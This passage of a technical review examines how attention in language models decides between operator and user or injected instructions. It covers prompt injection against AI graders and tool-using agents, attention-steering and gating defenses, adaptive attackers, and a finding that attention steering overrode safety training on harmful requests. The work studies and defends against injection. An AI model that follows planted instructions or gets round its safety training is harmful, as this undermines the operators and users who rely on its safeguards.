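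Both methods did much worse on a larger pretrained model that judged sentiment, where no correlation with the model's sensitivity to each word exceeded 0.14. Both leave out the value vectors, so they can't distinguish a push towards French from a push towards English. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that "influence" in rollout refers to an approximation, not to how the model's internal vectors actually change.

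Abnar and Zuidema studied models without a causal mask, and they warn that both methods are biased towards early tokens in models that have one, as chatbots do. A system prompt would therefore score well partly because it comes first. Rollout also mixes attention and the residual stream equally, and that mix fitted poorly when Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten real models.

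### Attention to a grading rubric

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct example in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, which covers prompt injection against chatbots that grade students' work. The operator's prompt contains a rubric, and the software inserts the student's answer into the middle of that prompt. A dishonest student adds an instruction to the answer. The boundary here is between the operator's instructions and the student's answer, which is untrusted.

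A case study on Qwen3-4B averaged attention over all heads and layers. Without an attack, each rubric sentence received between 0.005 and 0.015 of the attention. An injected instruction lowered attention to the rubric by about 0.001, compared with about 0.0002 elsewhere. The injected instruction also drew more attention than the rubric, which resembles the distraction effect.

They then added three defensive instructions, one at a time. Each reduced attention to the injected text. Given their percentages, that attention must have started at about 0.021.

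| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention to the defence | Attention to the injected text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the answer as data | Before the answer | 0.0733 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
| Warns about suspicious content | After the answer | 0.0712 | 0.0151 | about 28% |
| Restates the grading rule | After the answer | about 0.090 | 0.0143 | about 32% |

If the defences worked only by competing for attention, the third should have worked best. Li and colleagues attribute the first defence's success to its position and framing, because it gives instructions for handling the answer before the answer appears. The causal mask makes this plausible, because only a defence placed before the student's answer can change the answer's keys and values.

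However, the three defences also differ in wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of order. More importantly, "reduction" here means less attention to the injected text, not a fairer grade. Across the main experiments, a preventive instruction reduced the average share of this type of attack that raised the grade on Qwen3-4B from about 60% to 23%. But the case study doesn't show whether the defence that reduced attention most also protected the grades best.

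### Attending to one word and writing another

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, separated attention from output much more sharply. While a model processed a request for a poem, Ou edited its internal vectors so that it wrote about a different topic, without changing the prompt's text. This requires access to the model's internals, which a user can't get by typing, so it isn't prompt injection and doesn't test the system prompt's authority.

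For the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 99% of the poems were about the substituted topic, even though attention to the requested topic went up. In a version of the test that left the words naming the requested topic unedited, a 7-billion-parameter model gave those words two to three times as much attention as usual.

Ou then blocked attention to those words. Without the edit, the model lost the topic in every case, while blocking an equal amount of attention to random tokens did no harm. With the edit, blocking made no difference, and every poem was still about the substituted topic. The words therefore got more attention in the run where they seemed irrelevant than in the run where they were essential. The count couldn't have shown a small influence from the request, though, because it was already at 100%. When Ou warned the models that something was wrong, some wrote about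 both topics, which suggests that the request still had a little influence.

A small weight could also have a large effect. In unedited runs, the last few positions of the prompt accounted for only 6% to 8% of all attention to the requested topic. Blocking only that attention made the 7-billion-parameter model lose the topic in 92% of its answers. In a 14-billion-parameter version, the figure was 25%, so the smaller model's result may not generalize. Ou suggests that the larger model reads the topic from more positions, or that its remaining parts compensate for the missing ones.

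Ou looked for the cause in a simpler task, completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Certain heads normally attend to "Mary" and copy the name. After an edit that substituted "Alice", these heads attended to "Mary" at 100% to 120% of their usual strength but wrote "Alice". A random edit of the same size made them write neither name. According to Ou, the edit changed the content at the positions the heads read. In the notation used earlier, $\alpha_j$ stayed about the same and $v_j$ changed.

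This shows that attention can look normal while the output goes wrong, but it doesn't show that this happens when a user overrides an operator. A user's request for English can't change the value vectors of the system prompt. It can change only those of later tokens, such as the markers just before the reply.

### Instructions condensed into a full stop

If a few tokens carry most of an instruction, the attention share of the whole system prompt may be the wrong thing to measure. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models summarize an instruction before processing the input it applies to. The tests used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and short tasks, such as giving the opposite of an adjective or the usual color of an animal.

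In one experiment, researchers ran a model on an instruction followed by a query and saved the model's vectors at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They then gave the model the query with only a filler token in front, and replaced the filler's vectors with the saved ones. The right answer rose in the model's ranking even without the instruction. The model had therefore stored usable information about the task in that one position before it reached the query.

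In the French conversation, the full stop after "reply only in French" might do the same job. A head that attended to that full stop would be taking information from the operator's rule, but on an attention map it would look much like a head attending to an attention sink. Kobayashi and colleagues found that full stops and commas in BERT drew large weights and contributed little. Although BERT and OLMo-2 are very different models, the comparison shows why we can't tell from weight alone whether a full stop carries an instruction or contributes little.

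Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that layers worked together. Replacing the filler's vectors at two layers could help more than the two separate replacements combined:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the improvement in the answer's ranking, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the saved vectors at layers $i$ and $j$. In one task, about whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 together improved the ranking much more than either did alone, so an experiment that changes one layer at a time could miss an important part of the mechanism. Each prompt contained only one instruction, so the results don't show what happens to such a summary when a user contradicts the instruction.

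### What a causal test requires

To find out whether a head's reading affects the reply, researchers have to change the reading and check whether the reply changes. One method is to block the reading, as in the earlier experiment on questions about images.

Softmax then divides the blocked weight among the remaining tokens. If we block the request for English in the worked example, the system prompt's share rises from 20.4% to 51.1%, and the head's output goes from −0.398 to +0.511. About 0.60 of that change comes from removing the request's contribution, and the other 0.31 from the extra weight on the system prompt. Blocking therefore measures the effect of both changes, not just the influence of the blocked text.

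A drop in performance might also mean only that the intervention damaged the model. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of vision-language models, therefore repeats each blocking experiment on random heads or on a neighboring token. It selects the heads that matter on one set of examples, decides how many to use on a second, and measures the effect on a third. This guards against finding an effect only because the selection favored it.

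Researchers can also run a model on two prompts and copy internal vectors from one run into the other, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues did. This method needs controls too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires the swap to work better than both the same swap into random heads and a swap from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. If it worked no better than the second, the heads might be carrying only the general rule.

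*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) replaces attention weights and value vectors separately, to distinguish which tokens a model attends to from the information it takes from them. We can do the same in the worked example by swapping in either the weights or the values from a prompt in which the counter-instruction's 8 tokens are neutral, each with a score and value of 0.

| Weights from | Values from | Head's output |
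|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Conflict | −0.398 |
| Conflict | Neutral prompt | +0.204 |
| Neutral prompt | Conflict | +0.405 |
| Neutral prompt | Neutral prompt | +0.475 |

The head favors English only when the request both attracts attention and pushes towards English, so either swap alone makes it favor French again. An experimenter who tried only one swap would wrongly attribute the preference for English to the values alone (after the first swap) or the weights alone (after the second).

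Swaps have a weakness when instructions conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that some heads detect a conflict and others resolve it. Copying vectors from a conflict-free prompt into the heads that detect the conflict removes it, so the output improves, but the improvement doesn't show how the model would have resolved the conflict.

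To test the French conversation convincingly, researchers would start with cases in which the model answered in English. They would block the reply's attention to the request for English and check whether the model then answered in French rather than nonsense. For comparison, they would block attention to a part of the question about the Revolution that had received equal weight. They would also have to block the markers before the reply, in case these already carried information from the request.

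### Which claims have had one

The closest experiment to this concerns tool output. *IterInject* (2026) blocked attention to injected text in 28 successful attacks on an agent running on Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking it in the middle-to-late layers made about nine of the attacks fail (32%), compared with about four for the early layers (14%) and three for the last ones (11%). With so few cases, the difference between layers is suggestive at best. Most of the attacks still succeeded, possibly because the model could still attend to the injected text in the unblocked layers.

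*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) intervened layer by layer to find where a model's compliance with prompt injections can be changed. It found that this was possible at a late stage, by changing a small part of the model's internal vectors. The location also predicted a good layer for detecting injections. But knowing where compliance can be changed doesn't establish whether less attention to the original instruction caused it.

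The steering experiments by Zeng and by Balp-Straffon and colleagues show that changing Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream can affect whether the model follows the system prompt or the user's text. But neither experiment directly changed which tokens the attention heads attend to, so neither tests the claim that user text overrides the operator's instructions by drawing attention away from them.

Split-softmax and Xiang's boost changed attention to the system prompt, so their success is causal evidence that this attention matters. But both were tested on instructions that fade during long conversations or outputs, and neither test included a user who directly asked for the opposite of what the operator wanted.

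## Whether changing attention changes which instruction wins

Attention steering is the most direct test of the attention explanation. Researchers increase the attention a model pays to the system prompt while the model is running, then check whether its reply changes when the user's instruction contradicts the operator's.

In the worked example, the request for English turned one head's output from +0.475 to −0.398. The sum of exp(score) over all the text outside the system prompt rose from 60 to 212.7, while the system prompt's own sum stayed at 54.4. Adding a constant $c$ to every system token's score multiplies that 54.4 by $e^c$, so the system prompt regains its old share when

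$$c = \ln\frac{212.7}{60} \approx 1.27$$

The system prompt then has 47.5% of the weight again, the request has 39.6%, and the rest of the user's text has 12.8%. The output is $0.475 - 0.396 = +0.079$, so the head favors French again, but only slightly. The probability of "La" rises from 17% to 58%. It was 87% before the request, which still has a large share of the weight and pushes the output away from French. Returning the output to +0.475 takes about 2.2 points, which reduces the share of the rest of the user's text, including the question about the Revolution, to 7.3%.

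### Three rules for setting the bias

Three published methods change attention scores in this way without retraining the model. They differ in how large the bias is and which heads they apply it to. Let $S$ be the text to emphasize and $A_S$ its current share of attention in a head.

PASTA, the oldest of them, lowers the scores of all the other text, in selected heads only:

$$s_j' = s_j + \ln\alpha \quad \text{for } j \notin S, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

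Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so this is the same as raising the scores in $S$ by $-\ln\alpha$. PASTA's users choose the heads by steering them one at a time on a set of examples and seeing which ones help.

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced, works in every head but acts only if the share is below a target $\psi$:

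$$s_j' = s_j + \ln\frac{\psi}{A_S} \quad \text{for } j \in S, \text{ if } A_S < \psi$$

The further the share is below the target, the larger the bias. The new share still falls slightly short of the target, although people often describe the bias as guaranteeing a minimum share. After the softmax, the new share is $\psi/(1 + \psi - A_S)$, which is between 9.1% and 10% for a target of 10%.

InstABoost, by Guardieiro and colleagues, has the simplest rule. It adds the same constant to the instruction's scores in every head of every layer:

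$$s_j' = s_j + B \quad \text{for } j \in S$$

This multiplies the instruction's unnormalized weight by $M = e^B$. The table applies the three rules to the head in the worked example, assuming PASTA has selected that head.

| Method | Setting | Points added to $S$, in effect | System prompt's share | Other user text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 20.4% | 19.5% | −0.398 |
| PASTA | $\alpha = 0.01$ | 4.61 | 96.2% | 0.9% | +0.934 |
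| SpotLight | target 10% | 0 | 20.4% | 19.5% | −0.398 |
| SpotLight | target 47.5% | 0.85 | 37.4% | 15.3% | −0.099 |
| InstABoost | $M = 10$ | 2.30 | 71.9% | 6.9% | +0.506 |

Venkateswaran and Contractor used a 10% target for SpotLight throughout. With that target, SpotLight does not change this head, because the system prompt already gets twice that share of attention, and the head still favors English. A minimum share keeps an instruction from getting too little attention, but a strong competing instruction can still outweigh it.

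A fourth method gets a similar effect by changing the keys. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, compared the keys of the same text when a question made it relevant and when it didn't. In some heads the keys moved in a consistent direction. The method strengthens the part of each highlighted key that lies along such directions, which adds a term to the score:

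$$k_j' = k_j + g P k_j, \qquad s_j' = s_j + g\,\frac{q \cdot P k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $P$ picks out those directions and $g$ sets the strength. Editing the keys is faster than PASTA, because PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which modern software avoids storing. In Li and colleagues' comparison, PASTA added 1.03 seconds per input and nearly doubled memory use, while editing the keys added about 0.03 seconds.

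### A theory of competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues use Logicbreaks, a simplified model of a transformer that two of them helped develop, to explain why a constant boost should work. The model keeps a list of facts and applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, add that one". In the French conversation, the operator's rule would add "write in French", the request would add "write in English", and the question would add "give the date".

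At each step, attention goes almost entirely to the rules whose conditions hold, and divides equally among them. Suppose $m$ of these rules come from the instruction and $k$ from everything else. After a boost of $B$, the weights are

$$\text{instruction rule: } \frac{e^B}{m e^B + k}, \qquad \text{competing rule: } \frac{1}{m e^B + k}$$

A competing rule can defeat the instruction by erasing a fact that already holds, by forcing in a fact that the instruction doesn't support, or by cancelling a fact that the instruction was about to add. To erase or force a fact, the competing rule has to write a large enough number into the list. The boost shrinks the rule's weight, so that number must grow by at least a factor of

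$$F = \frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

which lies between 1 and $e^B$. With $e^B = 10$ and five rules on each side, $F$ is 5.5. With five instruction rules against 95 competing ones, it is only 1.45. The model's own earlier steps also count as competing rules, so $k$ keeps growing as it generates text and a fixed boost protects less and less. This is the dilution problem in another form.

The guarantee against cancellation has a different formula and is weaker, because the minimum strength it requires drops to zero when there are enough competing rules. This matters for the French conversation, because a model that answers in English has cancelled "write in French" as well as forced in "write in English".

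The user's question supplies competing rules too, and the same formulas show that every increase in $B$ lowers their weight. Below a certain weight, these rules can't add their facts, so the model might reply in perfect French without giving the date. Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that SpotLight has the same problem when its target is too high.

A test of the theory used a small network trained to solve logic puzzles. With a larger boost, erasing a fact or suppressing a rule took more copies of the competing text. Without any competing text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% with no boost to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$. The conditions were favorable because this network was trained only to apply rules. In a chatbot, the applicable rules won't have equal scores. In the worked example, the request scores two points higher than the system prompt before any bias is added.

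### What the three methods achieve

Guardieiro and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 15 tasks. The model had to express an emotion in six tasks, adopt a power- or wealth-seeking persona in four, comply with harmful requests in two, write less toxic text in one, and answer factual questions correctly in two. The table gives average success, from 0 to 1.

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
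|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Harmful requests | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Less toxic text | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Factual questions | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |

Increasing attention to some instructions made them more effective. With InstABoost, the share of replies that expressed fear rose from 0.50 to 0.92, and the share that expressed sadness rose from 0.60 to 0.94. It did not improve answers to factual questions, where telling a model to be correct can't supply knowledge it lacks.

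These tasks test how strongly a model follows an instruction more than whether it puts that instruction ahead of a conflicting one. The instruction came before the user's question, which usually didn't oppose it. In the two tasks with harmful requests, the instruction conflicted with the model's safety training. InstABoost helped the instruction override that safeguard, so attention steering strengthens whatever text it is applied to. But that result is hard to attribute to the instruction, because adding a random vector to the residual stream succeeded even more often (0.825).

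The predicted drawback did appear. In one example, the instruction was to sound sad and the user asked for a definition of art. SpotLight produced a sad answer about art with a target of 20%, but at 40% the reply was sad and did not answer the question. With InstABoost, the model still answered the question at $M = 19$, nearly the strongest setting tried, although the text became less fluent.

Venkateswaran and Contractor are more positive about SpotLight. They tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. Across seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight added 5 to 11 percentage points to the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction. PASTA's effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3. In five-turn conversations, accuracy dropped by 18.2% on average without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight.

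One of their experiments comes closer to a conflict between operator and user. The system prompt listed harmful topics and told the model to answer any request about them with one fixed sentence. Most chatbots refuse many such requests anyway, so how often the model used the operator's exact sentence is a better measure of the effect than how often it refused. SpotLight raised use of the exact sentence by an average of 9.7%, and by 28.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless request as well, an extreme case of too much attention to the system prompt.

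PASTA's figures in both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, and each team found its own method the most reliable. SpotLight did better with the fixed 10% target its developers used than in the comparison that tuned the target between 10% and 30%. Li and colleagues add that the original scoring for one of PASTA's benchmark tasks could reward an empty reply.

### Steering the operator's instruction against the user's

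Zeng and colleagues tested models on Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user give incompatible instructions. They steered the models' attention towards the system prompt's instruction and away from the user's. The models followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time without steering and 58% to 79% of the time with it, depending on the setting.

This is strong evidence that attention can determine which instruction wins, because the result required no retraining and no change to the prompt. But Zeng and colleagues included attention steering mainly as a comparison for their own method, V-Steer, which edits the value vectors and leaves the attention calculation unchanged.

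V-Steer first runs the model over the prompt once. For each head, it adds up how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction directly contribute to the most likely first token of the reply. Where the user's contribution is clearly larger, it changes the stored values:

$$v_j \leftarrow 3.5\, v_j \;\text{ for the system's instruction}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow 0.25\, v_j \;\text{ for the user's}$$

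The model then writes its reply from the edited values. In the worked example, the shares stay at 20.4% and 60.2%, but the output becomes

$$0.204 \times 3.5 - 0.602 \times 0.25 = +0.56$$

Multiplying the unnormalized attention weights by the same two numbers gives +0.53. The results are so close because changing either the weights or the values can make the correction.

The next table gives the range of system compliance rates across the benchmark's settings. The middle column covers the half of the settings in which Zeng and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt to insist on its instruction.

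| Model | No steering | Insistent wording | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7–11% | 11–18% | 79–86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9–10% | 9–12% | 70–76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4–18% | 25–32% | 75–92% |

V-Steer beat attention steering in every setting. Insistent wording helped far less, and in the one model whose attention heads were mapped, nearly the same heads still favored the user.

The choice of heads affected the quality of the text more than it affected compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering every head instead of only the selected ones raised compliance by about one percentage point, but it also raised the share of replies that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. Evidently the method doesn't need to pick exactly the right heads to change the outcome, which is useful because the first token of a reply is a poor guide to some conflicts, such as those over length.

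On IHEval, a broader benchmark that also covers conversation history and tool output, V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score from 11.4 to 38.3. Adding a written explanation of the hierarchy raised the score to 47.6, slightly above the 46.5 achieved by a method that retrains the model. V-Steer with the explanation matched or beat that method on three of four models.

Suppressing the user's text can hurt performance on ordinary tasks, since most of what users write isn't an attempt to override anything. V-Steer normally edits only the two conflicting instructions, which someone first has to find. A cruder version edits the entire system prompt and the entire user message. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this version lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.1 to 57.6. A gentler setting, which multiplied the user's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25, lowered the score by only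 1.9 points and still raised compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%.

Boosting the system prompt's values raised compliance to 42.5% even with the user's values unchanged. So in many of these conflicts, the system prompt was already pushing the model toward compliance, but too weakly to override the user's instruction.

The same method can also work in the opposite direction. Zeng and colleagues put both instructions in the user's message, attributed one to a majority and the other to a minority, and boosted the minority's. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the majority's instruction fell from 44.3% to 13.0% in the simpler setting. Steering gives more weight to whichever text the software's operator chooses, so it doesn't reveal an underlying tendency to follow the higher-ranked instruction.

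### Letting each head learn its own bias

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost leave the strength of the bias to a person or a fixed rule. Heads of Security, by Shilov and colleagues, learns it separately for each head. It adds an amount to each score that depends on the labels of the token doing the reading, $a$, and the token it reads, $b$:

$$s_j' = s_j + \ln \sigma(g_{ab})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the learned number $g_{ab}$ into a gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the token's unnormalized weight. A gate of 0.1 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the token's score.

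The three labels (trusted, untrusted and template) give each head nine gates, so Llama-3.3-70B, with 5,120 heads, has 46,080 numbers to learn. The rest of the model stays frozen. GPT-OSS-20B has 18,432 numbers to learn, including extra gates for its built-in attention sink.

Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one that followed the user and a rejected one that followed an instruction planted in untrusted text. They took the data and training objective from SecAlign, a defense that fine-tunes the model itself, adjusting 349 million numbers in Llama-3.3-70B. The two methods therefore differ mostly in what they are allowed to change.

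Their tests treated both the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, so the results apply to the boundary between the user and tool output, not the one between operator and user.

The strongest attacks came from a second model that had learned by trial and error to defeat a particular target. The table shows the highest success rate that any such attacker achieved on 100 unseen goals, next to the rate for a fixed set of attacks.

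| Model and attack | Undefended | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adaptive | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, adaptive | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The fixed attacks showed no clear difference between the three versions of GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI had trained that model to respect the instruction hierarchy, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 97% of the time. The improvement in the last column comes from fewer than 50,000 learned numbers per model. Because those numbers can only redirect attention, this is the best causal evidence that attention matters at this boundary.

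Attacks on Heads of Security can succeed more than 10% of the time, though. The 10% came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version. The attacker trained against Heads of Security reached only 3%, probably because it succeeded so rarely in training (3.2% of attempts, compared with 80.2% against SecAlign) that it had little to learn from. A better attacker might overcome this. In a separate test, attackers with full access to the model's internals reached 50% success against Heads of Security too, but they used roughly three times as much computation as they needed against the other versions.

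### What the gates cost

The defense that changes only attention mostly preserved the model's other abilities on ordinary tests, as might be expected. SecAlign and ASIDE, which rotates the vectors of data tokens, did well on single questions but often failed when the prompt included worked examples. For prompts with no attack, the table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and GSM8K (arithmetic), and the share of tasks completed on two agent benchmarks.

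| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | ASIDE | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 68.3% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K, one example | 93.6% | 70.9% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU-Pro, five examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | not tested | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% | not tested | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDojo | 53.7% | 67.0% | not tested | 58.5% |
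| Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDyn | 33.7% | 41.7% | not tested | 18.3% |

SecAlign scored 2.0% because it often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. Shilov and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut from training data that contained only single-turn prompts, and that the gates had too little freedom to learn the same shortcut. They accept that more varied data might fix SecAlign. ASIDE lost the ability to call tools on GPT-OSS-20B and completed at most 10% of the tasks on any agent benchmark.

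The last row is the main exception to the good results. On AgentDyn, Heads of Security completed barely half as many tasks as the undefended Llama, while SecAlign completed more. So the gates can remove information that an agent needs.

### Why some heads read more of the untrusted text

Most heads learned to give less weight to untrusted text, but a minority learned to give it relatively more. That may seem surprising if injections work by drawing attention, but Shilov and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model detect an injection. To test this, they switched off the gates of one group of heads at a time in GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to summarize emails and point out anything suspicious, and some of the emails contained an instruction to send a message.

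| Active gates | Followed the injection | Reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Gates that increased attention to untrusted text raised detection about two and a half times, which supports the suggestion. They also seem to have reduced obedience as much as the gates that decreased attention. If that result holds up, a model can resist an injection by attending to it more, and the total attention an injection receives is a poor measure of danger. But all four rates of obedience are below 1%, so the evidence for this is weak. With every gate active, the model reported fewer injections than it did with no defense, which would matter to a user who wants a warning.

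The differences between heads also matter for performance. Shilov and colleagues replaced the learned gates on GPT-OSS-20B with the same fixed reduction for untrusted text in every head. The next table gives the share of tasks completed under attack, then the attack success rate. AgentDyn has two learned results because they trained several versions.

| Gates | Relative weight of untrusted tokens | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
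|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, mild | × 0.24 | 60.8%, 11.1% | 50.5%, 24.3% |
| Uniform, strong | × 0.09 | 50.8%, 1.5% | 31.6%, 5.0% |
| Uniform, strongest | × 0.04 | 22.6%, below 0.4% | 2.7%, below 0.4% |
| Learned | varies by head | 59.6%, 1.1% | 50.2%, 8.9% or 45.9%, 3.9% |

Suppressing attention uniformly across heads blocks attacks, but at full strength it leaves the agent hardly able to do its job. Learned gates kept attack success low while the agent completed far more tasks. This result weighs against the InstABoost paper's argument that choosing heads is unnecessary because a small constant bias changes little in a head that mostly ignores the instruction. That argument may hold for a short instruction to sound sad, but an agent has to use the facts in a web page while ignoring its commands, and a single setting for all heads does this badly. The two experiments boosted different kinds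 of text for different purposes, so they don't settle which approach would suit a system prompt.

Heads of Security also requires the application to label which text is untrusted, and some text doesn't fit either label. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the instructions on the program's web page. The method also needs standard attention because it relies on a separate weight for each token, which some newer architectures never compute. Shilov and colleagues say that attackers can always adapt to a known defense, so no finite set of tests can establish that the defense is secure.

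### Why a repair doesn't identify the cause

These experiments show that changing attention can change which instruction a model follows. But fixing a failure by changing attention doesn't establish that lost attention caused it.

Suppose a head gives the system prompt 60% of its attention, the request for English 30%, and other text 10%. The system prompt's values are only +0.2, while the request's are −1, so the output is $0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.18$ and the head favors English. Adding 1.27 to the system tokens' scores raises their share to 84%, lowers the request's to 12%, and changes the output to +0.05, which favors the system prompt. Steering attention therefore reverses the result, even though the system prompt already had twice the request's attention and the head favored English because the system prompt's values were weak.

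In real models, too, repairing a failure doesn't reveal its cause. V-Steer changes values instead of attention, and it repaired more conflicts than attention steering did. If a successful repair revealed the cause, we would have to attribute the same failures to both attention and values. Adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream also reversed the outcome of some conflicts.

Changing attention can also change which role the model attributes text to. Shilov and colleagues applied the role probes of Ye and colleagues to GPT-OSS-20B. With Heads of Security, the probes identified tool output more accurately, and injected instructions resembled user text less. The gates might therefore work partly by correcting the model's confusion about roles, because a token that attends less to untrusted text in early layers carries a different mix of information into later ones. The training explanation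 also has some support, since each head learned where to attend during training.

The amount of attention needed to restore the operator's instruction could help show why it lost. In the worked example, the request took the equivalent of 1.27 points from the system prompt, and adding back exactly that much was only just enough to restore French. If a real model switched back to the operator's language once researchers restored the attention lost to the request, lost attention would be a good explanation. If it needed far more, there would have to be another problem, such as weak values or a missing preference for the operator. The methods tested so far set their strength by a fixed target, by tuning for success or by training, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.
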